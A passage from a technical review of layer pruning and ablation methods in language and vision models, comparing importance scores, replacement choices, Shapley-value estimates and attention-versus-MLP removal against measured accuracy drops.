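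In those cases, the first token of the right answer had typically fallen from first place to third or fourth among about 152,000 tokens. That is enough to spoil an answer when the model always writes its top-ranked token, but in a multiple-choice question the right option can still score higher than the three alternatives. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the full model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", but the pruned model still chose the right date from a list.

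The measured drop also depended on the prompt. Adding one worked example reduced the gap between the full and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili, and from 12.5 to 1 point in Arabic. With only the one-example prompt, the pruning would have seemed nearly harmless in Arabic.

Removing a layer can lower the probability of a right answer as well as its rank. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Performance on mathematics and programming dropped sharply at particular layers, while performance on news summaries mostly held up. They then gave the models 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy, and the probability of the right digit fell too. Since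 these sums required no long written solutions, the difficulty of producing such solutions can't fully explain the drops.

They also found that removing a layer can affect fluency and correctness differently. Around the layers whose removal hurt Qwen and Llama most on mathematics and code, the text remained largely normal. Removing layer 24 from Mistral made the model ramble after giving a valid answer, but its task performance didn't fall. Which of these layers appear important therefore depends on whether the score measures text quality or correct answers.

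### Perplexity and accuracy

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, examined whether models with lower perplexity also answer more questions correctly. They used seven search algorithms to choose seven or nine layers to remove from three models with about 8 billion parameters. The algorithms minimised either perplexity on web text or a loss based on the likelihood margin of the right answer on commonsense questions. For each model and number of layers removed, they correlated perplexity with average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests across the seven pruned versions.

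A positive correlation means lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. The median Spearman correlation was +0.55 when the algorithms optimised the answer margin, but −0.27 when they optimised perplexity. With seven data points, a correlation must reach 0.79 to be significant, and none of the twelve did. Several algorithms also chose identical sets of layers, so there were often fewer than seven distinct models. Kim and colleagues treat the results as general trends.

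The negative figure seems to come from a single test, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Among the versions of LLaMA-3-8B that had lost nine layers to perplexity pruning, accuracy on HellaSwag varied only from 55.6 to 57.6 per cent, but accuracy on BoolQ varied from 37.8 to 62.5. The lowest figure matches the share of BoolQ's validation questions whose answer is "no", so that model probably answered "no" every time. A small change in a model's default answer can thus move its BoolQ accuracy by more than 20 points and dominate the average. Recalculating the correlations from the published results without BoolQ gives a different picture:

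| What the algorithms optimised | Median correlation, six tests | Median correlation without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer margin | +0.55 | +0.62 |
| Perplexity | −0.27 | +0.42 |

Without BoolQ, all six correlations under perplexity pruning are positive. Dropping a test after seeing the results is questionable, and the samples are still tiny, but the original −0.27 is poor evidence that perplexity and accuracy conflict.

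A weaker correlation under perplexity pruning would be unsurprising anyway, because the models pruned that way hardly differed in perplexity. With seven layers removed, those versions of LLaMA-3-8B had perplexities from 19.4 to 22.6, compared with 24.8 to 278 for the versions chosen by answer margin. Other influences on accuracy can easily outweigh perplexity differences as small as those among the perplexity-pruned versions.

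Perplexity is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing a model pruned to minimise perplexity with one pruned using the answer margin. One algorithm removed nine layers from Qwen3-8B to minimise perplexity and reached 27.6. When the same algorithm used the answer margin instead, the resulting model had a perplexity of 967. Yet the two models had nearly the same average accuracy on the five tests other than BoolQ, at 56.2 and 55.0 per cent respectively. An importance score that perfectly predicted their perplexity would therefore be almost no help in predicting their accuracy.

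### Critical layers that survive further training

Some drops in mathematics performance are very consistent. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, studied four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger model (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They disabled each layer in turn and tested the models on 1,000 problems from GSM8K and 500 harder ones from MATH500.

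Layer 23 was critical in all the versions of Qwen, and layers 15 and 18 were critical in all the versions of Llama. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent. The pattern held on both sets of problems and at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. Noise can't explain it, since the same layers were critical each time and the standard error of an accuracy measured on 500 problems is at most 2.2 points.

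On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, no layer was critical in this way, and the largest drops were only 10 to 30 per cent. The consistency is therefore specific to mathematics, and a score that identified layer 23 as crucial to Qwen would be correct for mathematics but not for TriviaQA.

Versions of a model can share one or two critical layers and still differ in how much the other layers matter. Nepal and colleagues show the stability in plots but give no rank correlation between versions, and the critical layers alone would make a Pearson correlation high. An engineer looking for layers to remove needs to know whether the harmless layers also stay the same. The results also don't show that different models share critical layers, because Qwen's and Llama's were in different places.

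Song and colleagues appear to disagree, since they conclude that distillation redistributes reasoning across a model's depth. However, in their GSM8K experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version both lost at least 60 points when certain early or middle layers were removed, and the distilled version was only slightly more robust to the removal of later layers. Training could easily leave the same layers critical while making some of the others less important.

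### How unreliability limits the correlation

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects real differences rather than error. For performance drops, it is the correlation one would expect between two sets of drops measured in the same way on separate questions. Random error in a score or a drop doesn't change their covariance on average, but it increases their variances, which lowers the correlation. The expected correlation is approximately

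observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the drop)

If the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, the square root of their product is 0.73, so a true correlation of 1 would be measured as about 0.73, and a true correlation of 0.8 as about 0.59. The result is the same whichever measure is less reliable. For the cosine score, the limit comes almost entirely from error in the measured drops, because the score is averaged over a million tokens and has very little sampling error.

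The reliability of the measured drops depends on the number of questions and how much the layers really differ. The next table gives approximate values for ablated models with accuracy near 50 per cent, assuming the errors for different layers are independent.

| Standard deviation of the true drops | 100 questions | 500 questions | 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
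| 5 points | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 15 points | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Real values would be somewhat higher, because all the ablated models answer the same questions and share part of the error. The table still shows why critical layers are easy to identify and the rest are hard to rank. With 500 questions and true drops that differ by only a couple of points, a perfect importance score would have an expected correlation of about 0.66 with the measured drops. Excluding the first and last layers, as Hinostroza and colleagues did, removes some of the largest differences, which tends to make the remaining measurements less reliable.

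Researchers can estimate the reliability from data they already have. They split the questions at random into two halves, calculate every layer's drop in each half and correlate the two sets. Since each half has only half the questions, the Spearman–Brown formula converts the result, r, into the reliability of the full set:

2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.5, the full set has a reliability of 0.67. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates the true correlation. With only a few dozen layers, this estimate is rough and can exceed 1.

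Noise does not explain every weak correlation. Hinostroza and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 in OLMo. For noise alone to reduce a perfect correlation to that level, the drops would need a reliability of about 0.02, and the effects of layers 14 and 16 are too large for reliability to be that low.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the score and the drop are unrelated. If a researcher calculates both from the same small set of prompts, an unusual prompt can raise or lower both together, and the observed correlation can exceed the limit. Gradient estimates are particularly prone to this because they use the same prompts as the measurement they predict.

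Adding questions reduces only the random part of the disagreement. Suppose a score predicts multiple-choice drops perfectly, but those drops correlate at 0.5 with the drops measured on generated answers. Then the score also correlates at 0.5 with the drops on generated answers, even with unlimited questions. An engineer whose model will generate answers should therefore check the score against drops measured that way.

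## How the measured drop depends on what replaces the component

Disabling a component means choosing what to add to the residual stream in place of its output. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which is the loss of the component's information, from spoofing, which is the harm from misleading information in the replacement. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it can create a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion depends on what the component computed, so an importance score could predict performance drops well while mostly reflecting how badly the model reacts to the replacement.

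### How far each replacement moves the residual stream

Replacing a component's output a with another vector r has the same effect as adding r − a to the residual stream. The typical size of this change can be calculated from the length m of its average output and the root-mean-square distance v between that average and the component's outputs on individual prompts.

| Replacement | Typical size of the change | If m = 3 and v = 1 |
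|---|---|---|
| The average output | v | 1 |
| The output on a random other prompt | √2 · v | 1.41 |
| Zero, which is the same as skipping | √(m² + v²) | 3.16 |

Replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt changes the residual stream more than replacing it with the average output, because the swap removes one prompt's information and adds another's. Setting the output to zero removes both the prompt's information and the part of the output that is the same for every prompt, which can be much larger than the part that varies.

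Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing an attention head changed the length of the residual stream more than other replacements did. Zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M shortened the stream by about 5 per cent. The difference between replacements depended on the head, and for one head in GPT-2 small, all of them affected the final normalisation step similarly. Because that step can offset part of a lost contribution, zeroing can hide damage as well as add to it.

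### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation to reduce spoofing as far as possible. They replace the component's output with the same constant vector on every prompt, and choose the constant that minimises the remaining loss:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the output fixed at a, intact model)

Here L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. The component's importance is the loss that remains at a*. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about the current one.

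The optimal constant gives the lowest average loss of any replacement that ignores the current prompt. Suppose the component's outputs on three other prompts would cause losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 if each were used as the replacement on every prompt. Choosing among them at random gives an average loss of 0.5, while always using the best gives 0.2. The optimal constant removes as much information as the other replacements do, so any loss above the minimum must come from spoofing. In practice, Li and Janson start from the average output and improve it by gradient descent, so they find only an approximate minimum.

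They tested the method on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task described earlier. As a reference, they used each component's output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Optimal drop as a share of this drop (median component) | Rank correlation with the changed-names drop |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output on a random other prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
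| Average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Output with different names | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the drop under zeroing was avoidable. The order of the components also changed, which can alter a rank correlation with an importance score in a way that a uniform reduction would not. Given how each ranking correlates with the changed-names drop, the correlation between the zeroing and optimal-constant rankings must lie between 0.20 and 0.88. An importance score could therefore correlate much better with one ranking than with the other.

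Agreement with the changed-names drop doesn't prove that a method is right. The changed-names replacement preserves whatever a component does on every prompt of the task, and an optimal constant can preserve it too. A component that always added the same essential vector would have zero importance under optimal ablation, although skipping it might ruin the model's performance. An engineer who deletes layers without storing a substitute needs the drop from skipping. If the engineer instead stored one constant vector per deleted sublayer, which would take very little memory or compute, the optimal-ablation drop would be the relevant one.

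The replacement also affects restoration experiments. In GPT-2-XL, Li and Janson hid the subject of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the original outputs of five attention sublayers at a time. With random noise as the replacement, the best group recovered 20.2 per cent of the lost probability of the right answer. With an optimised constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0 per cent with noise and 1.7 per cent with the constant. The optimised constant made the important layers stand out much more clearly.

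### Swapping, zeroing and averaging in GPT-2 small

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared three replacements on 500 pairs of factual prompts. They replaced each of GPT-2 small's 24 sublayer outputs at the last token and measured the margin between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. Their score is the average squared change in this margin, divided by twice the margin's normal variance. The table gives the scores for two sublayers. The zeroing scores were calculated from the published differences.

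| Sublayer | Swapped with another prompt | Zeroed | Replaced by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 0 | 0.170 | 0.078 | 0.103 |
| Attention, layer 9 | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.027 |

Guo and colleagues report that the MLP in the model's first layer (layer 0) ranked highest under all three replacements. They take this as evidence that their conclusions don't depend on how they delete a component. They describe averaging as gentler than zeroing, but averaging changed the margin more for both of these sublayers. Averaging could never have the larger effect if the margin responded linearly and with the same sensitivity on every prompt.

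Swapping had the largest effect, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the wrong content it inserts. But a random swap moves the stream √2 times as far as averaging does, so if the response were linear, the squared change would double even if the content did no special harm. The actual ratios were lower, about 1.7 and 1.4, perhaps partly because the researchers chose similar prompts for the swaps.

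The agreement on the top-ranked sublayer covers only one small model, one task and one token position, and it doesn't show that the other 23 sublayers stay in the same order. It also depends on squaring the changes. If zeroing a sublayer raises the margin by 3 on one prompt and lowers it by 3 on another, the average squared change is 9 but the average drop is zero. When Guo and colleagues ranked sublayers by the average drop under zeroing, attention in layer 0 and the MLP in layer 8 came first. In their main comparison with standard importance measures, the MLP in layer 0 ranked only ninth under zeroing.

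The difference between zeroing and swapping a component also depends on the task. On name completion, zeroing the MLP in layer 0 changed the margin more than swapping it did, the reverse of the result for factual recall. Also on name completion, swapping attention in layer 9 had a much larger effect than zeroing it.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) provides a weaker check, on weights instead of outputs. It compares setting damaged weights in Gemma-3-1B to zero with setting them to their matrix's overall average, and finds qualitatively similar results. The averages had only 0.002 times the norm of the weights they replaced, so the two replacements were almost identical.

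### A control of the same size

Replacing a component with an optimal constant reduces spoofing, but it doesn't measure how much damage any change of the same size would cause at that point in the network. Kousar and Zia (2026) measured that damage directly in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention sublayers with Mamba sublayers, which process a sequence through a running state.

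They first replaced a sublayer's output with its average, which changes the residual stream by some vector. For the control, they shuffled the entries of that vector and added the result instead. If the original vector were (3, 0, −4), the shuffled one might be (−4, 3, 0). Both have length 5 and are added at the same place, but the direction of the shuffled vector is unrelated to what the sublayer computed. The difference between the two drops in accuracy is the content effect, the part of the damage that depends on the direction of the change.

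Kousar and Zia used 50,000 images and averaged over ten shuffles for each sublayer. They also tested the attention sublayers of two vision transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Small. In the table, the content share is the typical content effect divided by the typical drop, corrected for noise. A share of 0 means shuffled changes reproduce every drop.

| Model | Average drop (points) | Rank correlation of real and shuffled drops | Content share |
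|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three models, the three most damaging sublayers ranked in the same order under the shuffled control as under real ablation. Ablating the top one lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and the control lowered it by 1.29, so its top rank is not evidence that it computes anything especially important. One sublayer clearly differed, with a drop of 0.23 points when ablated and 0.04 under the control. The rankings were less similar in the two larger models, where the drops were tiny. Even the correlation of 0.83 comes from only 12 sublayers, and its 95 per cent interval is about 0.41 to 0.96.

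Shuffling can create unusual activations by moving large values into channels whose values are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore tried a second control that keeps every number in its channel but flips about half of the signs at random. In MambaVision-T, it gave nearly the same average result. This control is a less demanding test because the other half of the channels change exactly as in the real ablation.

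The study also replaced sublayer outputs with outputs from other images. This ranked MambaVision-T's sublayers almost exactly as averaging did, with a correlation of 0.96, but it reduced performance significantly more for 7 of the 12. Swapping changes the output more than averaging does, which would explain both results.

These findings matter for importance scores because the control preserves the size of the change. Among MambaVision-T's six attention sublayers, the size of the change relative to the residual stream correlated at 0.97 with the real drop. The cosine score also depends heavily on the relative size of a sublayer's output, so it could predict drops well without reflecting what the sublayer computes. However, size was not enough to predict the drops across both types of sublayer. For changes of about the same relative size, ablating one attention sublayer caused a drop of 0.58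 points, while ablating one Mamba sublayer caused a drop of 0.08. The Mamba sublayers always come earlier within a stage of the network, so either their type or their position could explain the difference.

### Similar controls in language models

The same control is possible in any network with residual connections, because every replacement adds a vector to the stream, and researchers can shuffle that vector. But the result for MambaVision may not carry over to language models. DeiT-Small, a plain stack of transformer layers, is the most similar of the five models to a language model, and its content share was by far the highest. Language models also often have a few channels with very large values, which could make shuffling too harsh a control.

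Several language-model studies use related controls but match something different. The closest is *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which compares how strongly a model's predictions respond to bypassing layers at different points in training, using changes of matched size. In one comparison, a very small shift in the response became distinguishable from zero only after an adjustment for size and depth. The method separates a layer's sensitivity from the size of the change, but it doesn't test whether an uninformative change would do the same damage.

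*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces the residual stream at a repeated name with either the stream from a prompt with a different name or a random vector of the same length. Both replacements match the original in length, but they can change the stream by different amounts. A random vector is nearly at right angles to the original, so it changes the stream by about √2 times the stream's length, probably much more than a different name does. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compares removing chosen layers with removing the same number of random layers. This controls for the number of layers removed but not for the size of the change.

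### When patching and ablation disagree

Activation patching, which swaps in an output from a chosen prompt, can also give a different result from zeroing for a reason unrelated to unusual activations. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a simplified model whose decision is determined by the sign of its components' summed contributions. The following example uses the proof's numbers for two components.

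| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Prompt B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Prompt B, component 1 patched from A | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Prompt B, component 1 zeroed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Patching component 1 or component 2 alone flips the decision on prompt B, but zeroing either one does not. Patching changes the total by 1.5, the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, while zeroing changes it by only 0.5, the component's contribution on prompt B. No later component compensates for the loss in this example, so a small drop under ablation can occur without self-repair.

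Zeroing a component can also change the result when patching it does not, so neither test can replace the other. If a component contributes −1.5 on both prompts and the rest of the model contributes +0.5 on prompt B, patching leaves the total on prompt B at −1, but zeroing flips it to +0.5.

Khemais proves that removing a direction from one component's output weights is equivalent to removing it from the component's output during the run. The replacement value therefore explains the disagreement, although Khemais presents the result as a difference between changing activations and editing weights.

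In the example, component 1's output from prompt A is sufficient to change the decision on prompt B, but its normal output on prompt B is not necessary for the original decision. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching can also test necessity, by inserting activations from a corrupted prompt into an intact run. If a circuit needs two components at once, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not repair it, so ablation finds both components and restoration finds neither. The reverse happens when either component is enough.

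Khemais also found that patching and ablation gave different results in a small transformer trained on an artificial lookup task. Patching the first layer's MLP flipped the answer in 85 per cent of 20 test pairs, while removing the corresponding directions from its weights left 57 per cent of answers correct. The effect was only partial, since the ablation still caused many errors. The experiment shows that training can produce this partial effect, but not how common it is in large language models.

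Researchers therefore need to match the ablation to the importance score they are testing. A direct-contribution score measures what a component adds on one prompt, which is closest to what zeroing removes. A gradient estimate of a swap should predict the effect of that swap, and it can be accurate even if it correlates poorly with the drop from zeroing.

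## Removing several layers at once

A single-layer ablation measures how much performance a model loses when one layer is removed and all the others are intact. An engineer who wants to remove a quarter of the layers needs to know how much the model loses when those layers are removed together. Adding up the single-layer drops can underestimate or overestimate this loss.

### Why the drops do not add

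Suppose layers A and B supply the same information, and either one is enough. Removing either layer alone doesn't change accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. The single drops add up to zero. Now suppose instead that A prepares information that only B can use. Removing either layer or both then lowers accuracy by 40 points, because each is useless without the other. The single drops add up to 80.

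The Shapley value takes into account how layers affect accuracy in combination. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Applying it to layers involves removing all the layers being studied, putting them back one at a time and recording how much each raises accuracy. A layer's Shapley value is the average of that increase over all possible orders of putting the layers back.

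| Relation between A and B | A's contribution if it goes in first | A's contribution if it goes in second | Shapley value of A | Drop from removing A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Each needs the other | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

B's values are the same as A's, so the two Shapley values add up to the joint drop of 40 in both cases. For a model with n layers, the Shapley value of layer i is

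φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of layers that leaves out i, |S| is the number of layers in the set, and v(S) is the performance of a model that keeps only those layers.

A has a Shapley value of 20 in both cases, so the value can't distinguish layers that duplicate each other from layers that depend on each other. Engineers need to know the difference because removing only A is harmless in the first case but badly hurts performance in the second. Comparing the drop from removing both layers with the sum of the drops from removing each alone helps tell the two cases apart. A joint drop larger than the sum suggests that the layers can replace each other, while a smaller one suggests that they depend on each other or that one removal already left performance with little further to fall.

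### Interactions in real models

In real models, the drop from ablating several components together can be larger or smaller than the sum of their individual drops. Gong and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's three name mover heads together with the eight backup heads responsible for part of its self-repair. The eleven individual drops added up to 0.67 logits, but the joint drop was 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint drop was about equal to the sum, so strong interactions seem to be specific to heads with related functions.

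*Accordion* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a model that runs some of its layers a second time. When each layer's second pass was removed separately, the increases in loss added up to 0.053, but removing all the second passes together raised the loss by only 0.013. The sum therefore overstates the benefit of the second passes about fourfold.

Replacing layers with something simpler can also do much more harm when several are replaced at once. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, replaced the last layer of Mistral-7B with a linear map, which approximates the layer's contribution by multiplying its input by a fixed matrix. The map had 6.3 million parameters, compared with the layer's 218 million, and raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five layers this way raised perplexity by 151.

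Mistral's perplexity was about 11.3 before any replacement, so the loss rose by 0.14 with one layer replaced and by 2.66 with five. Five increases of 0.14 would total only 0.7. Salfati attributes the rest to errors that accumulate in the residual stream and change the inputs of later layers, which linear maps then approximate less well. However, the layer replaced alone was the last one, which was also the easiest to replace. A linear map explained 93 per cent of the variance in its contribution, compared with 64 per cent for layer 25. Replacing any of the other four layers alone would probably have raised the loss by more than 0.14, and without those separate measurements, we can't tell how much of the damage came from interactions. Salfati also measured perplexity on only 16 held-out samples.

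### Estimating Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values for a language model is impossible in practice. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that 32 layers require 32 × 2³² evaluations. This figure counts the same sets of layers repeatedly, since 32 layers form only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different sets. Even so, testing each set once, at one per second, would take 136 years.

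In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) made an early attempt to estimate Shapley values with a practical amount of computation. They scored attention and MLP sublayers separately and removed only runs of up to four neighbouring sublayers. For LLaMA-3-8B, which has 64 sublayers, this leaves about 250 ablated models to test. In each of three models, they found three "cornerstone" sublayers with much higher Shapley values than the rest. These were always the first layer's attention and MLP, plus the MLP of another early layer. They then ablated each sublayer on its own and averaged the drop in performance over six multiple-choice tests.

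| Model | Share of total Shapley value in the top three sublayers | Average drop for a cornerstone sublayer | Average drop for any other sublayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

The Shapley values and the performance drops from removing single sublayers clearly agree about the cornerstones. Removing one cornerstone usually reduced the LLaMA models to chance performance, though Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tests. Some agreement is inevitable, because the drop from removing a sublayer alone is one of the terms in its estimated Shapley value. Zhang and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, and the averages don't show whether the two measures rank the remaining sublayers similarly.

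The table also shows that the drops from removing single layers can't simply be added to predict the drop from removing several. In LLaMA-3-8B, three drops of 29.3 per cent and 61 drops of 1.6 per cent add up to 186 per cent, but a model can't lose more than 100 per cent of its performance. Much of the excess arises because a model already performing at chance can't get much worse.

Both of Zhang and colleagues' shortcuts are questionable. They argue that models with many missing sublayers perform at chance, so leaving those models out doesn't change the order of the Shapley values. But LLaMA-3-8B can lose many more than four sublayers and still perform above chance. When He and colleagues removed the eight attention sublayers with the lowest cosine scores, the model's average accuracy on four tests fell only from 67.6 to 67.4 per cent.

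Testing only neighbouring sublayers relies on the assumption that distant ones interact weakly. Hinostroza and colleagues found signs of a longer-range interaction in Mistral, where layer 31 became less important for mathematics after they removed layer 23. They suggest that layer 31 had been correcting the harmful effects of layer 23. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may bias the estimates.

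In *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs*, Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues (2024) compared Shapley values, based on the loss on web text, with similarity scores in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Removing the layers with the lowest Shapley values kept the loss lower than removing those with the lowest cosine scores, but it reduced accuracy on the MMLU exam much more. The Shapley method removed mostly layers from the first half of the model, while the cosine score favoured removing layers from the second half. Hu and colleagues' lists show a similar difference in depth between the layers selected by perplexity and those selected by the cosine score.

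Low loss and high exam accuracy may require different layers, so the Shapley value itself was not necessarily the problem. When Siddiqui and colleagues based the Shapley values on the MMLU test questions, the method beat the cosine score on MMLU. They treat this result as an upper limit, because the method had access to the test answers.

The loss-based Shapley values worked about as well as the similarity scores for attention sublayers alone, but worse for MLPs. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the Shapley values of attention sublayers may be easier to estimate.

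They also added each removed layer's average output back to the residual stream. This improved MMLU accuracy by 5 points or more at some stages of pruning, but accuracy still collapsed after about the same number of removals. Using the average can also be worse than skipping a component entirely. When Salfati skipped the MLP in Mistral's last layer, perplexity rose by 3.05, but replacing the MLP's output with its average raised perplexity by 4.51.

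### Attention and MLP sublayers

Removing several attention sublayers usually harms a model much less than removing the same number of MLPs. The pruning figures in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, described earlier, come from 2024 experiments by He and colleagues, who also removed whole layers. In each case, they removed the components with the lowest cosine scores and averaged accuracy over eight tests.

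| Removed | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2% | 70.3% |
| 8 attention sublayers | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| 8 MLPs | 61.9% | 53.4% |
| 8 whole layers | 60.7% | 58.6% |

Mistral performed better with eight whole layers removed than with eight MLPs removed, even though removing a layer also removes its MLP. Because He and colleagues scored layers and MLPs separately, the eight MLPs were not necessarily the ones in the eight layers. The cosine score may have been a poor guide to which MLPs to remove. Alternatively, an attention sublayer may hurt performance when the MLP that normally follows it is missing.

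Eight MLPs are also much larger than eight attention sublayers. In Mistral, eight MLPs contain more parameters than all 32 attention sublayers. In Llama-2-13B, an MLP has about twice as many parameters as an attention sublayer, so a fairer comparison is between eight MLPs and 16 attention sublayers. Removing the 16 attention sublayers left accuracy at 66.1 per cent, still higher than the 61.9 per cent without the eight MLPs. It also made the model 1.29 times as fast, compared with 1.08 times without the MLPs.

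Attention sublayers are not expendable without limit, as He and colleagues' results for two other models show.

| Attention sublayers removed | Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | Llama-2-70B (80 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | 73.9% |
| 8 | 67.4% | 73.7% |
| 16 | 55.4% | 73.8% |
| 32 | – | 73.8% |
| 48 | – | 66.9% |

Removing eight sublayers from Llama-3-8B lowered performance by 0.2 points, and removing eight more lowered it by another 12. Interactions between sublayers could explain the larger drop, because the model may have lost both members of a pair that could replace each other. But a method that removes the least important sublayers first should also do more damage later, even if the effects simply add up. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove the second eight sublayers while keeping the first eight.

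Other experiments support the general result. *Attention Is All You Need but You Don't Need All of It* reports that removing a third of the attention sublayers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reduced average performance by 0.9 per cent. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of LLaMA-3-70B's attention sublayers, which reduced performance by 1.8 per cent. They also found redundant attention in models with random weights. An untrained model has no performance to lose, so redundancy in these models can only mean that attention changes the residual stream very little. Low cosine scores for attention are therefore partly a product of the architecture, and they don't show that attention does little in a trained model.

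*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* found that removing attention sublayers often made the models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy, even when accuracy barely changed. On one set of film reviews, removing a single attention sublayer from Llama-2-7B raised accuracy from 62.3 to 78.0 per cent, while removing four raised it only to 71.4. Like the losses, the gains from individual removals don't reliably add up.

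### Pruning as a test of scores

Researchers often test an importance score by using it to prune a model and measuring how well the smaller model performs. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, choosing layers by either measured accuracy or the cosine score and recalculating the scores after each removal. They did not retrain the pruned models. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, on which the full model averaged 70.0 per cent.

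| Calibration set | Ranking by accuracy | Ranking by cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions for the same test | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| A tenth of the training questions for all eight tests | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Web text (C4) | 50.2% | 59.7% |

The top row covers eight pruned models per method, one for each test, while every other row covers one per method. Random guessing would average 34.4 per cent. With task-specific calibration, ranking by accuracy preserved 93 per cent of the full model's margin above chance, compared with 71 per cent for the cosine score. More than half of the difference came from two tests, BoolQ and MMLU.

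With C4 as the calibration set, ranking by accuracy keeps the layers that help to predict the last token of a web text, and these are evidently not the layers needed for the exams. Calibrating on related tasks worked better. Using only ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, gave an average of 63.2 per cent. Using PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, gave 56.3 per cent and left the model close to guessing on MMLU. The cosine score hardly changes with the text, so the choice of calibration set makes little difference to its results.

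Much of the accuracy method's advantage came from recalculating the ranking after each removal. Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers just once, using each test's training questions, and removed the lowest quarter together. Test scores then averaged 60.6 per cent when layers were ranked by accuracy and 59.9 per cent when they were ranked by the cosine score. BoolQ exaggerates the problem, because a small change in the model's default answer can greatly affect its score on that test. On the other seven tests, the averages are 61.8 and 58.4 per cent, compared with 65.1 per cent for accuracy with recalculation, so ranking only once still lost about half of the advantage over the cosine score.

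The ranking also changed for mathematics in Mistral. Layer 17 was moderately important at first but became highly important after Hinostroza and colleagues removed some later layers. Several layers initially seemed harmful because removing any one of them raised accuracy, but most of this gain disappeared once layer 23 was removed. Accuracy was 0.22 after eight layers were removed according to the original ranking, and 0.44 when the ranking was recalculated after each removal.

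Even with recalculation, choosing the best layer to remove at each step may not give the best set. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the two layers with the smallest single effects were not the best pair to remove. However, removing the best pair gave a perplexity of 15.43 instead of 15.45, a negligible improvement.

Their own method uses Shapley values. They measure perplexity for a sample of models with different combinations of layers removed, train a small neural network to predict perplexity for other combinations, and estimate the Shapley values from its predictions. The table compares the method with ShortGPT, which uses the cosine score, and SLEB, which recalculates a loss-based ranking after each removal. The figures are perplexities for LLaMA-3-8B on WikiText-2.

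| Layers removed | ShortGPT | SLEB | Estimated Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.9 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
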